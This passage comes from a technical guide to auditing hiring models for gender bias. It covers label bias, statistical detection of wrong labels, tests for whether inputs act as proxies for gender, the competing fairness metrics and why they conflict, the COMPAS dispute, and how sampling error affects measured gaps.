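Without either, an assessor can at least report how the conclusions depend on the assumption. Fogliato and others, cited by Legast and colleagues, developed a sensitivity analysis to find out when label bias could make fairness measurements misleading. In the running example, an assessor who thinks the recruiters missed 10% to 30% of the qualified women should report that 156 to 200 women were qualified.

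### Collecting new judgements

If no second measure exists, the employer can create one for a sample. It could draw 100 women and 100 men at random, remove names, pronouns and other signals of gender from their applications, and ask people who don't know the original decisions to judge the applications against written criteria. If these reviewers judge correctly, they should find about 40 qualified people in each group. The recruiters would have accepted all 40 qualified men but only about 28 of the 40 qualified women, or 70%. With so few women, that estimate has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so the sample is large enough to detect a bias of this size but not a mild one.

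Hiding gender from reviewers does not remove every bias. Reviewers who undervalue part-time work will mark down many of the same women the recruiters did, even if they don't know who is a woman. The written criteria therefore need checking against what the job requires. It can also be hard to hide gender in a detailed application without removing relevant facts.

Another approach is to leave the signals in and vary them. Isley and colleagues note that researchers alter application materials to change which group decision-makers think an applicant belongs to. If reviewers give the same application lower marks under a woman's name, the employer has direct evidence that those reviewers react to gender. Unless the original recruiters take part, though, the result only suggests that gender also affected the old labels.

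If several people labeled the data, the assessor can compare their labels. *Mitigating Label Bias via Decoupled Confident Learning* (Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky, 2023) cites a study of Twitter posts in African American English. Paid annotators disproportionately labeled these posts toxic, although speakers of the dialect understood them as harmless. A majority vote among the annotators would not have corrected this, because they tended to make the same mistake. An assessor should therefore look for annotators who differ in background or knowledge. Two recruiters who agree about a candidate may share a prejudice, and when they disagree, someone still has to work out who is right.

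Labels can also be biased when different people label different groups. In *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026) used photographs of skin lesions that two to five people had outlined, some tightly and others loosely. To simulate label bias, they gave images of darker skin the loose outlines more often. The same could happen by accident in hiring if the strictest recruiter handles the jobs that most women apply for. Assigning applications to recruiters at random would prevent it.

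### Searching for wrong labels statistically

Reviewers can use several methods to look for signs of label bias in the training data. These methods take little effort and can help reviewers decide where to look first, but they all depend on an assumption from outside the data.

#### The separation difference

Ceccon and colleagues train a model on the recorded labels and compare how well it separates positives from negatives in each group. Let A(m, w) be the probability that the model scores a random man with a positive label above a random woman with a negative one. The first letter always stands for the person with the positive label. The separation difference is

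> SD = ½ × [A(m, w) − A(w, m) + A(m, m) − A(w, w)]

SD can be regrouped as the difference between two scores. The first is how reliably the model ranks men with positive labels above a group of people with negative labels, half men and half women. The second is the same score for women with positive labels, and it is subtracted from the first. Ceccon and colleagues expect a positive SD when labels are biased against women, because qualified women then have both positive and negative labels and are harder to separate.

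When they flipped labels as in their other experiments, the measure rose with the share of labels flipped for nearly all their datasets, but it barely changed for Compas, which contains records of US defendants. They don't say what value would be too high, so the measure is useful mainly for comparing datasets.

SD can also miss mistakes in the labels when the inputs don't reveal the sensitive attribute. In the running example, if the CVs reveal both ability and gender perfectly, SD for the most accurate model is 0.04 (counting ties as half). If they reveal ability but not gender, all qualified applicants get the same score and SD is zero, although the recruiters made the same mistakes. This might explain the result for Compas, where the inputs reveal ethnicity poorly. However, the measure did rise on Folktables, where they reveal it no better.

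#### Confident learning for each group

Confident learning flags a label as suspect when a model confidently predicts the opposite. Li and colleagues developed a version called DeCoLe that treats each group separately:

1. Train one model per group on the recorded labels, and score each person with a model fitted to other people.
2. In each group, compute the average score of the people with positive labels and the average score of those with negative labels.
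3. Flag a negative label if the person scores at least as high as the group's average positive, and a positive label if the person scores no higher than the group's average negative.

The running example shows why separate thresholds matter. If the CVs reveal gender, the 60 misjudged women score 70%. The average score for positive labels is 88% across all applicants, so a single threshold would miss all of them. Among women alone the average is 70%, so DeCoLe flags all 60. It would also flag them if they really lacked a license and their labels were correct.

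Li and colleagues created an artificial population of 10,000 and mislabeled 40% of the minority group's positives as negative and 20% of the majority group's negatives as positive, with a 5% error rate for everyone else. DeCoLe found more of the wrong labels in both groups than ordinary confident learning, which left the minority group with a higher share of wrongly negative labels than removing people at random would have. The researchers had designed the data so that the inputs predicted the label very differently in the two groups, which favors a method with a separate model for each group.

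They also tested DeCoLe on online posts aimed at young adults or at seniors. The possibly biased label came from a single question about whether a post was hate speech. They compared this label with a more expensive measure that covered eight aspects of hate speech and excluded inconsistent raters. DeCoLe found more of the labels that disagreed with this measure than ordinary confident learning did, and the two methods' flags were correct at similar rates. DeCoLe's assumptions are still restrictive, because they require error rates to depend only on a person's group and true label. They would fail if recruiters mainly misjudged women who were borderline candidates or had career breaks.

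Parikh and colleagues use confident learning only to audit the labels, which may suit many assessors better. They compare how often the model confidently disagrees with the labels in each group, and in which direction. They warn that the disagreements may come from the model's own errors. For a skin-lesion dataset with only one outline per image, they treat their results as exploratory because they cannot attribute the differences between groups to label error alone.

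#### Influence functions

An influence function estimates how a model's error on one case would change if a particular training case counted for slightly more. For training case j and test case k, the estimate is

> influence of j on k ≈ −∇L(k) · H⁻¹ · ∇L(j)

L is the model's error on a case, ∇L measures how that error changes as the model's weights change, and H measures how sharply the average training error curves around the final weights. A training case with a positive influence increases the model's error on the test case. Training cases that increase the error on many misclassified test cases may have wrong labels.

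Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026), in *Detecting Labeling Bias Using Influence Functions*, first tried this on handwritten fours and nines from MNIST, a standard dataset. They relabeled 20% of the nines in the training data as fours. At one threshold, the method caught almost 90% of the wrong labels and flagged only 0.40% of the others.

The method worked much less well on chest X-rays, where the researchers had changed 20% of the positive labels for fluid around the lungs to negative. Wrongly labeled images still tended to have higher influence, but their values overlapped heavily with those of the other images. For one misclassified X-ray, only three of the ten most harmful training images had a changed label. The researchers suggest that the model may not have learned the images well enough, and that computing H for only its last layer may have made the estimates less reliable. Results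 for CVs would probably be closer to those for X-rays than to those for handwritten digits.

A hiring audit may also lack unbiased test labels. Jørgensen and colleagues altered only the training labels, so their test labels did not contain the added bias. If the recruiters who labeled an employer's training data also labeled its test data, a qualified woman they marked "unsuitable" will count as misclassified when the model correctly predicts "suitable". The method would then treat the correct training labels that led to this prediction as harmful. The employer would first need a set of trustworthy labels, which again means re-labeling a sample.

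### How much error is too much

The recruiters' labels in the running example are 94% correct overall. That figure doesn't show how the errors are distributed, and errors concentrated in one group do more damage than the same number spread at random.

Jackson, Groth and Harmouch (2025) tested this in *Fault Lines* with 22 classifiers on 15 datasets covering health, finance, education and social benefits. To simulate biased errors, they changed labels only for people with a chosen characteristic, and mostly in one direction. In a hypertension dataset, for example, they altered the labels of people living in poverty to imitate missed diagnoses.

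Random label errors did surprisingly little harm to many models. A version of gradient boosting designed to withstand noise, which combines many small decision trees, became only modestly worse even when 40% of the labels were wrong. Biased errors were harmful in much smaller amounts. When they affected 7% of labels, the AUC of ResNet, a neural network, fell by 4.4% on average.

Some models seemed robust to biased errors but became much less fair. In a dataset on unemployment, 30% biased noise increased one neural network's gap in predictive parity by 700%. This gap is the difference between groups in how often a positive prediction is correct. A percentage increase can look dramatic if the original gap was tiny, and 30% is a lot of noise, so the ResNet result is more relevant to most employers. Jackson and colleagues also found that transformers, the type of network behind large language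 models, seemed more robust to biased errors than boosting, though their results varied more and depended on tuning.

None of the 15 characteristics was gender, and the size of the effect will differ between hiring datasets. Still, an assessor should ask for two error rates, each reported separately for women and men, rather than accept a single accuracy figure for the labels. These are the share of qualified people wrongly marked "unsuitable" and the share of unqualified people wrongly marked "suitable".

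## Checking whether the inputs reveal gender

Biased labels do more damage when the inputs reveal gender, so an assessor who has checked the labels should next find out how much the inputs reveal. This requires a record of each person's gender, stated or guessed, even if the model never receives it. Starting with single inputs is easiest because people can understand and discuss them. But a model receives all its inputs at once, so the assessor also has to test them together.

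### One input at a time

The simplest check is to count the women and men for each value of an input. Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues did this for the Adult income records in *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (2024). One input, "relationship", describes how a person is related to the head of the household.

| Value of "relationship" | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Husband | 1 | 19,715 |
| Wife | 2,328 | 3 |
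| Unmarried | 3,928 | 1,197 |
| Not in family | 5,870 | 6,713 |
| Own child | 3,376 | 4,205 |
| Other relative | 689 | 817 |

"Husband" and "wife" reveal gender almost perfectly, and together they cover 45% of the people in the data.

When there are hundreds of inputs, assessors can't read a table for each one, so they usually compute one number per input, such as its correlation with gender. Correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line. It can therefore be zero even for an input that reveals gender, such as one whose highest and lowest values both belong mostly to women.

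Mutual information picks up any kind of pattern. It measures how much knowing the input reduces uncertainty about gender. Vologdin, Tao and Gilad (2026), in *Measuring Database Unfairness via Dependency Quantification Under Differential Privacy*, give the standard formula:

> mutual information = Σ P(a, b) × log [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))]

P(a, b) is the share of people who have both value a of the input and gender b. P(a) is the share who have value a, and P(b) is the share who have gender b. If the input and gender are independent, P(a, b) equals P(a) × P(b), so every logarithm is zero and so is the total. Otherwise the total is positive.

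In the Adult dataset, the mutual information with sex is 0.271 for relationship, 0.112 for marital status and 0.005 for education. Weerts and colleagues' figure for relationship matches the table above only with natural logarithms. The highest possible score for sex in this dataset is then 0.64, not the 1 they give as the top of the scale. Relationship therefore removes about 43% of the uncertainty about sex, rather than the 27% that a scale from 0 to 1 would imply. An assessor should always compare the score with its maximum.

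Both measures are averages over everyone, so they can miss an input that reveals the gender of only a few people, even though a model could use it to penalize them. Suppose 19 of the 500 women and 1 of the 500 men in the running example mention a women's sports team. Anyone who mentions one is 95% likely to be a woman. Yet the correlation with gender is only 0.13, and the mutual information is 0.01 out of a possible 0.69, because the other 980 CVs don't mention such a team.

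Small groups can also matter legally. Weerts and colleagues discuss a British case about a swimming pool that gave free entry to people who had reached the state retirement age, then 60 for women and 65 for men. The rule disadvantaged only men aged 60 to 64, but it still counted as direct sex discrimination, which a defendant generally cannot justify.

### Sharma's local test

Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, proposes a test that looks for the most revealing part of an input. Sharma works for Upstart, an online lending company, which funded the research and has applied for patents on the methods. The test has three steps:

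1. Divide the input into regions. For an input with categories, each value is a region. For a number such as years of experience, a region could be a range that contains a tenth of the people.
2. Compute the protected group's share of the people in each region.
3. Compare the highest share with a threshold, T.

The threshold depends on the group's share of the whole population, p:

> T = B × p / (1 − p + B × p)

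B is the strength of evidence that the assessor requires, measured as how many times as common the region must be among members of the group as among everyone else. With B = 19, T is 0.95 for a group that makes up half the population and 0.37 for one that makes up 3%. If T were fixed at 0.95, the region would have to be about 614 times as common among members of the smaller group as among everyone else, rather than 19 times. In the running example, mentions of a women's sports team are 19 times as common among women as among men, so women's share exactly reaches the threshold.

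When Sharma applied the test to Adult with B = 19, it flagged the occupation "private household service". Women make up a third of the dataset but 94% of the 242 people in that occupation. The correlation between this occupation and being a woman is only 0.09.

The test can also miss inputs that reveal a moderate amount about many people. Of the 22,379 people in Adult who are married to a civilian spouse, 89% are men. The test does not flag this value because it is only about four times as common among men as among women. Yet its correlation with gender is 0.43, so it reveals far more about gender overall than the household occupation does. Assessors should therefore use the local test alongside the averages.

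The result also depends on B, and the mathematics does not determine what B should be. Sharma uses 19 in most of the experiments and 3 in another. Setting B to 3 would lower the threshold for women in the running example to 0.75. Lenders have no common standard either. *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), based on 35 interviews, found that firms' tests for discrimination vary widely. Sharma suggests measuring inputs that reviewers have already accepted, such as credit scores, and using them as reference points. This would make decisions more consistent, but it would not show that the reviewers were right to accept those inputs.

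#### Chance and guessed gender

Searching many small regions produces false alarms. If 200 hobbies each appear on five CVs and have nothing to do with gender, about six of them will appear only on women's CVs by chance. Sharma recommends comparing the lower end of a confidence interval, instead of the observed share, with the threshold. For the 20 people who mention a women's sports team, the lower end is about 0.82, so this more cautious test would miss an input that any reader would recognize as revealing gender. Reading through the rare values helps catch such inputs.

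Guessing gender causes a different error. Suppose a method gives every woman a 90% probability of being a woman and every man a 10% probability. A region that is 95% women will then appear to be 86% women. Sharma corrects for this by lowering the threshold to 86%. The correction works only if errors in the guesses are unrelated to the input under test. For example, an employer that guessed gender from first names cannot use those guesses to test how much first names reveal about gender.

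### All inputs together

Inputs that reveal little separately may reveal gender in combination. Weerts and colleagues give the example of a boys' school that later admitted girls. Together, the school's name and the number of years since graduation identify the older graduates as men, though neither does alone. Sonna and Grastien (2025), in *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions*, found that everyone in a set of German credit records who was both single and borrowing to buy a car was a man. A pattern like this may not hold for new applicants, so an assessor should check it on other data.

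Nobody can list every combination of inputs that might reveal gender, so the assessor trains a classifier to predict gender from the same inputs the model receives, then computes its AUC on people outside the training data. Ceccon and colleagues obtained their AUCs this way, including 0.93 for gender in Adult and 0.69 for ethnicity in Compas. AUC is more useful here than accuracy because, if 90% of applicants are men, a classifier that always predicts "man" is 90% accurate but has an AUC of 0.5.

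A low AUC may mean only that the classifier was too simple. A linear classifier adds a fixed number of points for attending a particular school and for each year since graduation, so it cannot represent a rule that applies only to that school's older graduates. Weerts and colleagues recommend using the same type of model for the classifier as the one being assessed. If the assessed model works from numerical representations of text, the classifier should receive the same representations.

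One of Sharma's experiments shows how much this choice matters. It used 10,000 artificial records, a fifth of them from the protected group, and a single numerical input. In one version, about 91% of the people in a narrow range near the middle belonged to the group. Ranking everyone by the input's value gave an AUC of 0.52, close to chance, but a decision tree could separate out that range and reach about 0.72.

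Even the best classifier can have a low AUC if the inputs reveal the gender of only a few people. If the sports team were the only revealing item in the running example, the AUC would be 0.52. The assessor should therefore also check how often the classifier is right about the people for whom it is most confident. Sharma suggests future research on a similar check for language models, in which a classifier would estimate group membership from a whole text and flag texts that reveal it too clearly.

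### Résumés without names

Many employers try to hide gender by removing names. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (Leininger, Veit and colleagues, 2026) tested what signs of gender remain without names in German résumés written by language models. The researchers paired each of 30 anonymous profiles from a job-matching company with 20 women's and 20 men's names, and each model wrote a résumé for each of the 1,200 combinations. Because every profile appeared with every name, the women and men had the same qualifications.

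The researchers then removed names and contact details and neutralized gendered words. For example, they changed "Beraterin" (female consultant) to "Berater" and merged the male and female words for salesperson into one form. They trained a linear classifier on word frequencies and tested it on résumés from profiles not used in training.

| Model that wrote the résumés | AUC for gender | AUC for ethnicity (German or Turkish name) |
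|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.900 | 0.499 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.915 | 0.540 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.754 | 0.503 |

The most revealing word was "Fachkraft", a gender-neutral term for a specialist, which all three models used more often for women. For men, GPT-4o-mini tended to use the gendered equivalent, "Fachmann", while Gemini more often used "Profi" (professional). The researchers had merged "Fachmann" with its female form, "Fachfrau", but this did not hide gender because GPT-4o-mini used the neutral word more often for women.

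These are small, older models, and newer ones may choose words differently. Applicants may also write differently from these models. Real women and men differ in their jobs and hobbies, so their CVs could reveal more than these did. The low AUCs for ethnicity are only weak reassurance, because a classifier that counts single words can miss subtler signals. Still, the results for gender should concern an employer that has a language model summarize applications and removes the names afterwards, because the names may already have influenced the wording.

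### The coefficient-shift test

An input that reveals gender may have no effect on a model's predictions if it doesn't help predict the label. The coefficient-shift test checks whether an input's weight partly reflects the effect of the protected attribute. The assessor fits a regression without the attribute, fits it again with the attribute, and compares the input's two weights. In Žliobaitė's salary example, adding ethnicity lowers the weight of education from 128 to 100, a drop of 22%.

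Colorado's insurance regulator included this comparison in a 2023 draft rule for life insurers. Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, applied it to quotes that 34 car insurers in Illinois gave for the same driver profile in 923 zip codes. The possible proxy was the average cost of claims in a zip code, and the protected attribute was whether at least half of its residents were non-white. Huang and Hooker flagged an insurer if the shift was statistically significant and exceeded 10% of the original weight.

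Huang and Hooker found that the usual significance test missed shifts because it treats the two weights as independent. Both weights come from the same quotes, so the test overstates the uncertainty about the difference between them. Correcting this reduced the standard error by 92% on average. The usual formula found no significant shifts, while the corrected one found them at all 34 insurers, 16 of which also exceeded the 10% threshold. Huang and Hooker chose that threshold themselves, and it separated some insurers with similar shifts, such as one at 10.2%, which was flagged, and one at 9.3%, which was not.

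An employer should run the test on the labels used for training rather than on the model's outputs. Suppose a firm sets pay with the formula that Žliobaitė fitted without ethnicity, 602 + 128 × years of education. Education explains these outputs exactly, so its weight stays at 128 whether or not the regression includes ethnicity. The test therefore detects no shift, although the formula gives education too much weight. The test does detect the shift when run on the original salaries.

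A shift in the outputs is also hard to interpret, because it can arise when the assessor's regression leaves out something that the insurer uses and that differs between neighborhoods. Huang and Hooker controlled only for claims costs and whether the zip code was in Chicago, and they present their results as an illustration of the method. A shift in the labels could likewise come from either biased labels or a missing legitimate input.

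### Revealing gender and using it

Weerts and colleagues distinguish between proxy capacity and proxy use. Inputs have proxy capacity if they could stand in for a protected attribute, and proxy use occurs when they influence the model's output as stand-ins for that attribute. For example, a photograph usually reveals skin color, but a model that receives photographs does not necessarily treat people differently because of their skin color. A model may also ignore a revealing input because other inputs predict the label better. Leininger and colleagues likewise describe the gender signals in the résumés they studied as a precondition for bias, not as evidence of discrimination.

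If the recruiters in the running example had made no mistakes, and the CVs clearly showed both gender and who was qualified, a classifier could predict gender with an AUC of 1. Yet the most accurate hiring model would give every qualified applicant a 100% chance of the label "suitable" and every unqualified applicant 0%, regardless of gender. Finding out whether a particular model uses gender requires a paired test.

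## Comparing outcomes between groups

An assessor can also compare a model's results for women with its results for men. The several ways of doing this measure different things. This section illustrates the differences with a model that exactly copies the recruiters in the running example, selecting the 140 women and 200 men they marked "suitable".

### Selection rates

The demographic parity gap is the difference between two groups' selection rates:

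> demographic parity gap = P(Ŷ = 1 | man) − P(Ŷ = 1 | woman)

Ŷ = 1 means that the model selects the applicant, and the vertical bar means "given that the applicant is". In the example, the gap is 40% − 28%, or 12 percentage points. The gap shows whether the model selects women and men equally often, without accounting for their qualifications.

The selection-rate ratio divides the lower rate by the higher one, which gives 28 / 40 = 0.70. *Beyond Internal Data* (2025) notes that small shifts in the rates can change a ratio a lot. If a firm selects 2% of women and 3% of men, the gap is one percentage point but the ratio is 0.67. The ratio also depends on whether one counts selections or rejections. The model in the example rejects 72% of women and 60% of men, so the ratio of those rates is 0.83. Reporting the two selection rates avoids both problems.

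The usual threshold for the ratio is the four-fifths rule. Under the 1978 federal guidelines on employee selection (EEOC, 2024), enforcement agencies generally regard a rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The model in the example fails this test.

The rule allows exceptions in both directions. A ratio above 0.8 can count as adverse impact if the difference is significant "in both statistical and practical terms", or if the employer discouraged women from applying. A ratio below 0.8 may not count if the numbers are small and the difference is not statistically significant, or if a recruiting drive made the female applicants atypical. The EEOC may soon withdraw the guidelines. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal has gone to the White House for review. According to the National Law Review, the withdrawal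 would not affect how other agencies apply the guidelines.

### Error rates and calibration

The other common measures also use Y, the label. The equal opportunity gap is the difference between true positive rates:

> equal opportunity gap = P(Ŷ = 1 | man, Y = 1) − P(Ŷ = 1 | woman, Y = 1)

It shows whether qualified women and qualified men have the same chance of selection. Equalized odds is a stricter standard. It also requires equal false positive rates, meaning that the model selects the same share of unqualified women as of unqualified men. Vargas and Delgadillo (2026), in *Analysis of Performance and Fairness of Classification Algorithms*, combine the two comparisons into one number:

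> average absolute odds difference = ½ × |difference in false positive rates| + ½ × |difference in true positive rates|

Without the absolute values, a model that selected too few qualified women and too many unqualified ones could score zero.

Calibration concerns the model's scores. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, calls a score well calibrated if people with the same score are equally likely to be positive in both groups:

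> P(Y = 1 | score = s, woman) = P(Y = 1 | score = s, man), for every score s

Calibration shows whether an employer can read a score the same way for a woman as for a man. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) also requires the score to be correct, so that 70% of the people who score 0.7 are positive. Predictive parity is a similar comparison, but only among the people the model selects.

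The table applies these measures to the model that copies the recruiters.

| Measure (women, men) | Y = recruiters' labels | Y = true qualifications |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 28%, 40% | 28%, 40% |
| True positive rate | 100%, 100% | 70%, 100% |
| False positive rate | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |
| Qualified share of those selected | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% |
| Qualified share of those rejected | 0%, 0% | 17%, 0% |

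The equal opportunity gap is 0 when measured with the recruiters' labels but 0.30 when measured with true qualifications, because any bias in the labels carries over to measures that use them. The model also satisfies equalized odds and calibration when measured with the recruiters' labels.

The same labels would also make a good model look biased. A model that selected all 400 qualified applicants would select 17% of the women labeled unqualified and none of the men labeled unqualified. Only 70% of the women it selected would be labeled qualified. An assessor might conclude that the model favored women, and correcting for this would restore the recruiters' bias.

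Selection rates don't use labels, so they do reveal a difference here, though not what caused it.

### How wrong labels distort the measured gap

An assessor who doesn't know how the labels are wrong cannot tell whether the measured gap is too large or too small. Parikh and colleagues trained models to outline regions in photographs of faces, after shrinking the outlines on some of the women's photographs. When the share of photographs with shrunken outlines rose from 50% to 75%, the gap in accuracy fell from 11.4 to 10.0 points measured against the altered outlines, but rose from 5.5 to 17.0 points measured against the originals. The gap measured with the biased labels was therefore too large at 50% and too small at 75%, and it shrank even though the model was getting worse for women.

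Labels that nobody altered on purpose can have a similar effect. *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation* scored one model's outlines of breast tumors against two sets of labels. The gap in scores between the youngest and oldest patients was 0.056 with automatically produced labels and 0.040 with labels from expert radiologists.

Random errors tend to make gaps look smaller, so a small gap on noisy data is weak evidence that the real gap is small. Suppose the employer checks the model with a work test that gives the wrong result for a random 20% of women and men. Among people who pass, the model would have selected 51% of the women and 73% of the men, a gap of 22 points instead of 30. Vargas and Delgadillo found a related pattern when they flipped up to 40% of the labels at random in four datasets. Accuracy generally fell,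 but the average absolute odds difference mostly stayed level or shrank. They altered the data before dividing it into training and test sets, so the result reflects changes in both the models and the measurement.

Machine-produced labels can also make a small difference between groups statistically significant. *False Confidence* (2026) evaluated a model's outlines of the neck bones against another model's predictions instead of experts' outlines. The difference between age groups became smaller but statistically significant, because the two models agreed so closely that most of the random variation disappeared. The difference was too small to matter clinically under either set of labels.

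A further problem is that many employers learn how well people do the job only if they hire them. In the running example, everyone the model selects turns out to be qualified, so the employer's records would show no difference between women and men and would omit the 60 qualified women the model rejected. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) warns that a decision rule trained to minimize the gap among accepted people can learn to mask the gap in the whole population. An employer can use a second model to predict the missing outcomes, but that model's errors distort the measured gap. Testing a sample of rejected applicants is more reliable.

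### Why a model cannot satisfy every measure

Even with perfect labels, the measures can conflict because the groups differ in their base rates, the share of each group that is truly positive. Suppose 100 women and 100 men apply for a nursing job, and 50 of the women but only 20 of the men are qualified. A model selects 80% of the qualified people in each group, and 80% of the people it selects in each group are qualified.

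| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 50 | 20 |
| Qualified and selected | 40 | 16 |
| Unqualified and selected | 10 | 4 |
| Unqualified applicants | 50 | 80 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |

An unqualified woman is four times as likely to be selected as an unqualified man. To equalize the false positive rates at 20%, the employer could select 12 more unqualified men. But then only half of the selected men would be qualified, compared with 80% of the selected women.

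Chouldechova gives the equation behind this:

> FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

FPR is the false positive rate, p is the base rate, PPV is the share of selected people who are truly positive, and FNR is the share of truly positive people whom the model misses. If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ, unless the model makes no false positives or finds no truly positive people.

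Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for scores. They ask for calibration, the same average score for qualified people in both groups, and the same average score for unqualified people in both groups. A short calculation shows why these conflict. Let *a* be the average score of qualified people and *b* that of unqualified people. In a calibrated model, a group's average score equals its base rate, so

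> p = p × a + (1 − p) × b, which rearranges to p / (1 − p) = b / (1 − a)

If *a* and *b* are the same for women and men, *p* must be the same too. The only exception is perfect prediction, where *a* is 1 and *b* is 0, so the right-hand side is undefined. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that coming close to all three conditions requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction. The result also applies to scores that people assign by hand.

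Biased labels can make the three conditions seem to conflict when they don't. In the running example, women and men have the same true base rate of 40%, so a model can satisfy all three. But in the recruiters' labels, the base rates are 28% for women and 40% for men. An assessor who trusted those labels might accept unequal error rates as mathematically unavoidable.

### The COMPAS dispute

The best-known argument over these measures concerns COMPAS, a tool that the company Northpointe developed to score how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In 2016, the news organization ProPublica published an analysis of 7,214 defendants in Broward County, Florida. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the main figures:

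| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend, but labeled high-risk | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| Reoffended, but labeled low-risk | 28.0% | 47.7% |

ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe replied that among people labeled high-risk, similar shares of each group reoffended. Other critics of ProPublica pointed out that the scores were calibrated.

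Both sides' numbers were correct. Chouldechova reports that 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the white defendants in the data reoffended. With those base rates and ProPublica's error rates, her equation gives predictive values of about 63% and 59%, which are indeed similar. The equation also shows how much of the gap in false positives comes from the base rates. If 61% of the people labeled high-risk in each group had reoffended, and COMPAS had missed 37% of reoffenders in each, the false positive rates would still have been 42% for Black defendants and 26% for white defendants. Chouldechova also found considerable differences in error rates when she used a higher cut-off for "high-risk" than ProPublica's, which some critics thought was too low.

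People still disagree about whether the gap in false positives amounts to bias, and mathematics alone cannot settle the question. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) quotes Megan Stevenson, who wrote in 2018 that unequal false positive rates do not measure racial bias as she defines it. But a person who would not have reoffended is harmed by a wrong label, however common reoffending is in their group. Chouldechova shows that when a high-risk label brings a harsher penalty, unequal error rates lead to unequal penalties for people who behave the same way.

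It also takes the base rates as given. COMPAS data records rearrests, so uneven policing may account for part of the difference between 51% and 39%.

Northpointe's defense also covered only people labeled high-risk. *Fairness Is More Than Algorithms* (2025) compared how long defendants went without a rearrest and found a racial difference among those labeled low-risk, but detected none in the medium- and high-risk groups. In the running example, the difference between women and men appears only among the people the model rejects, so a comparison limited to the people it accepts would miss it.

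### Sampling error and small groups

A gap measured on one set of applicants is partly due to chance. With n people in each group and a selection rate of p, an approximate 95% confidence interval for the demographic parity gap is

> gap ± 1.96 × √[p(women) × (1 − p(women)) / n(women) + p(men) × (1 − p(men)) / n(men)]

For the running example this gives 12 ± 6 points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. The interval for the ratio runs from 0.59 to 0.84, so even with 1,000 applicants the employer can't be sure that the underlying ratio is below four-fifths. If only 50 women and 50 men had applied and the employer had selected 14 women and 20 men, the ratio would still be 0.70, but the interval for the gap would run from −6 to 30 points. Error rates are even less certain, because a true positive rate uses only the qualified applicants, and there would be just 20 of them in each group.

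This approximation is inaccurate for very small samples. Fisher's exact test is a better choice there and, as DCI Consulting notes, has no minimum sample size. Suppose an employer selects one of five women and three of five men. There are 210 ways to choose four people from ten, and 110 of them are at least this uneven, so a random draw would produce a difference at least this large 52% of the time. The ordinary Z test gives 20%. When numbers are too small, the EEOC guidelines suggest adding evidence from a longer period, which works if the selection procedure has stayed the same.

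A result that is not statistically significant doesn't show that the model treats the groups equally. The interval from −6 to 30 points is compatible with both no difference and a very large one. Assessors should report the interval so that readers can see this.

When an assessor looks at combinations of attributes, such as older women from an ethnic minority, some groups will inevitably be small. *When Fairness Metrics Disagree* (2026) measures the gap in error rates across more than two groups as the highest group's rate minus the lowest. If the same calculation is applied to selection rates, the gap can be large by chance when groups are small. For example, if ten groups of 50 people each had the same underlying selection rate of 40%, the gap between the highest and lowest observed rates would average about 21 percentage points.

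One remedy is to pull unreliable estimates towards the overall average. *MESD* (2026) does this when comparing how stable a model's explanations are for different subgroups, and the same formula works for selection rates:

> adjusted rate = α × group's rate + (1 − α) × overall rate, where α = n / (n + λ)

A larger λ pulls a group's adjusted rate more strongly toward the overall rate. For example, if an employer selects one of ten older women and 34% of all applicants, setting λ to 20 moves the older women's rate from 10% to 26%. This adjustment prevents false alarms, but it can conceal real discrimination against a small group, so the assessor should publish the original counts too.

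### Averages that hide opposite gaps

Outcomes can differ greatly between subgroups even when the demographic parity gap is zero. Suppose a model selects 50% of younger women and older men, but 30% of older women and younger men. If the four groups are equally large, the selection rate is 40% for women, for men, for older people and for younger people. Older women do worse than older men, but this is visible only when gender and age are analyzed together. Similarly, a model could favor men for engineering jobs and women for nursing jobs, and the two differences could cancel out in the overall rates. This also matters when testing language models.

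An overall gap can also appear when there is none within any job. Suppose the 1,000 applicants in the running example had applied for two jobs:

| | Women selected | Men selected | Selection rate for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job A | 72 of 160 | 180 of 400 | 45% |
| Job B | 68 of 340 | 20 of 100 | 20% |
| Total | 140 of 500 | 200 of 500 | 28% and 40% |

The model selects women and men at the same rate for each job, but more women applied for the job that was harder to get. An assessor should therefore calculate the gap in selection rates for each job as well as overall. Dividing the data further requires more care. For example, comparing people with the same seniority would hide discrimination if the firm had unfairly denied women promotions in the past.

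### When gender is missing or guessed

All these comparisons require knowing each person's gender. *A Survey on Fairness Without Demographics* (Kenfack, Ebrahimi Kahou and Aïvodji, 2024) describes several reasons an organization may not know it. The organization may never have asked, privacy law may restrict what it can collect or use, and people may decline to answer or answer inaccurately.

If gender is missing for only some people, the assessor can work out the smallest and largest gaps consistent with the data. Suppose 50 women and 50 men in the running example did not state their gender, and the model selected 34 of these 100 people. Among the other 900, it selected 28% of women and 40% of men. The gap is smallest if all 34 selected people of unknown gender were women and the 66 rejected were men, and largest in the reverse case. The gap therefore lies between 2 and 20 points. That range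 is wide, but calculating it requires no assumption about who declined to answer. Leaving out the 100 people gives a gap of 12 points, which is right only if they resemble everyone else.

If the assessor guesses gender from names, random mistakes shrink the gap by a predictable amount:

> measured gap = true gap × (1 − share of men among guessed women − share of women among guessed men)

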